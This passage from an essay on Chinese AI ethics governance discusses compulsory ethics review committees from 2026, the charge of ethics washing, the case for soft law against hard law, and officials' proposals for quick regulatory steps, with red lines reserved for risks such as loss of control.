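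Now that review is compulsory, a company takes a greater risk if its ethics committee exists only on paper. Companies must keep records, register their committees and high-risk projects with the government, and report every year. They must also protect their committees' independence, but the members may still be reviewing their own employer's products. The 2026 measures do not require decisions to be published. Members of the public can report violations, but only the applicant can appeal. When a company sells to the police, the government that organises the second review is also the customer. If Wang Shuixing is right that ownership is the root problem, these committees will probably achieve little, because they leave the owner in charge.

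Defenders of ethical norms reply that norms can adapt faster than law. Du organised the special section that contains his article with Yang, and its introduction describes ethical governance as more flexible and agile than legal governance. Zhang, Zhang and Tan also want to start with "soft law", meaning norms without legal penalties, because traditional rules lag behind the technology. This is a good reason to begin with norms, but it doesn't answer the charge of ethics washing, because a company can quickly adopt a norm and then ignore it. China's move from guidance in 2021 to compulsory AI review in 2026 is a better answer, provided that the reviewers are willing to reject projects.

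Speed is also a theme of *当技术挑战伦理，治理如何跟上？*, a set of interviews that Wang Meihua (2026) published in July in the overseas edition of the *People's Daily*, the Communist Party's newspaper. Liang Zheng of Tsinghua University recommends "small, quick steps". When a problem appears, officials should first see whether existing rules can deal with it, issue guidance if they can, and legislate once people understand the problem better. Liang makes an exception for dangers from the technology itself, such as loss of control. For these he wants red lines in advance, as with human embryo editing. Sun's demand for a public decision before dangerous research begins is closest to this exception.

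Official attention has also spread to international rules. Two examples from the interviews are a new World AI Cooperation Organization with 29 founding countries and an industry ministry action plan on international AI ethics.

Liang wants companies to divide responsibility according to the level of automation while they are still designing the car. Like Luo and Li, who discuss Tesla's Autopilot, he complains that some carmakers encourage drivers to trust level 2 cars too much. A review committee could deal with this before the car goes on sale, since it has to consider whether the company properly discloses the system's purpose and risks.
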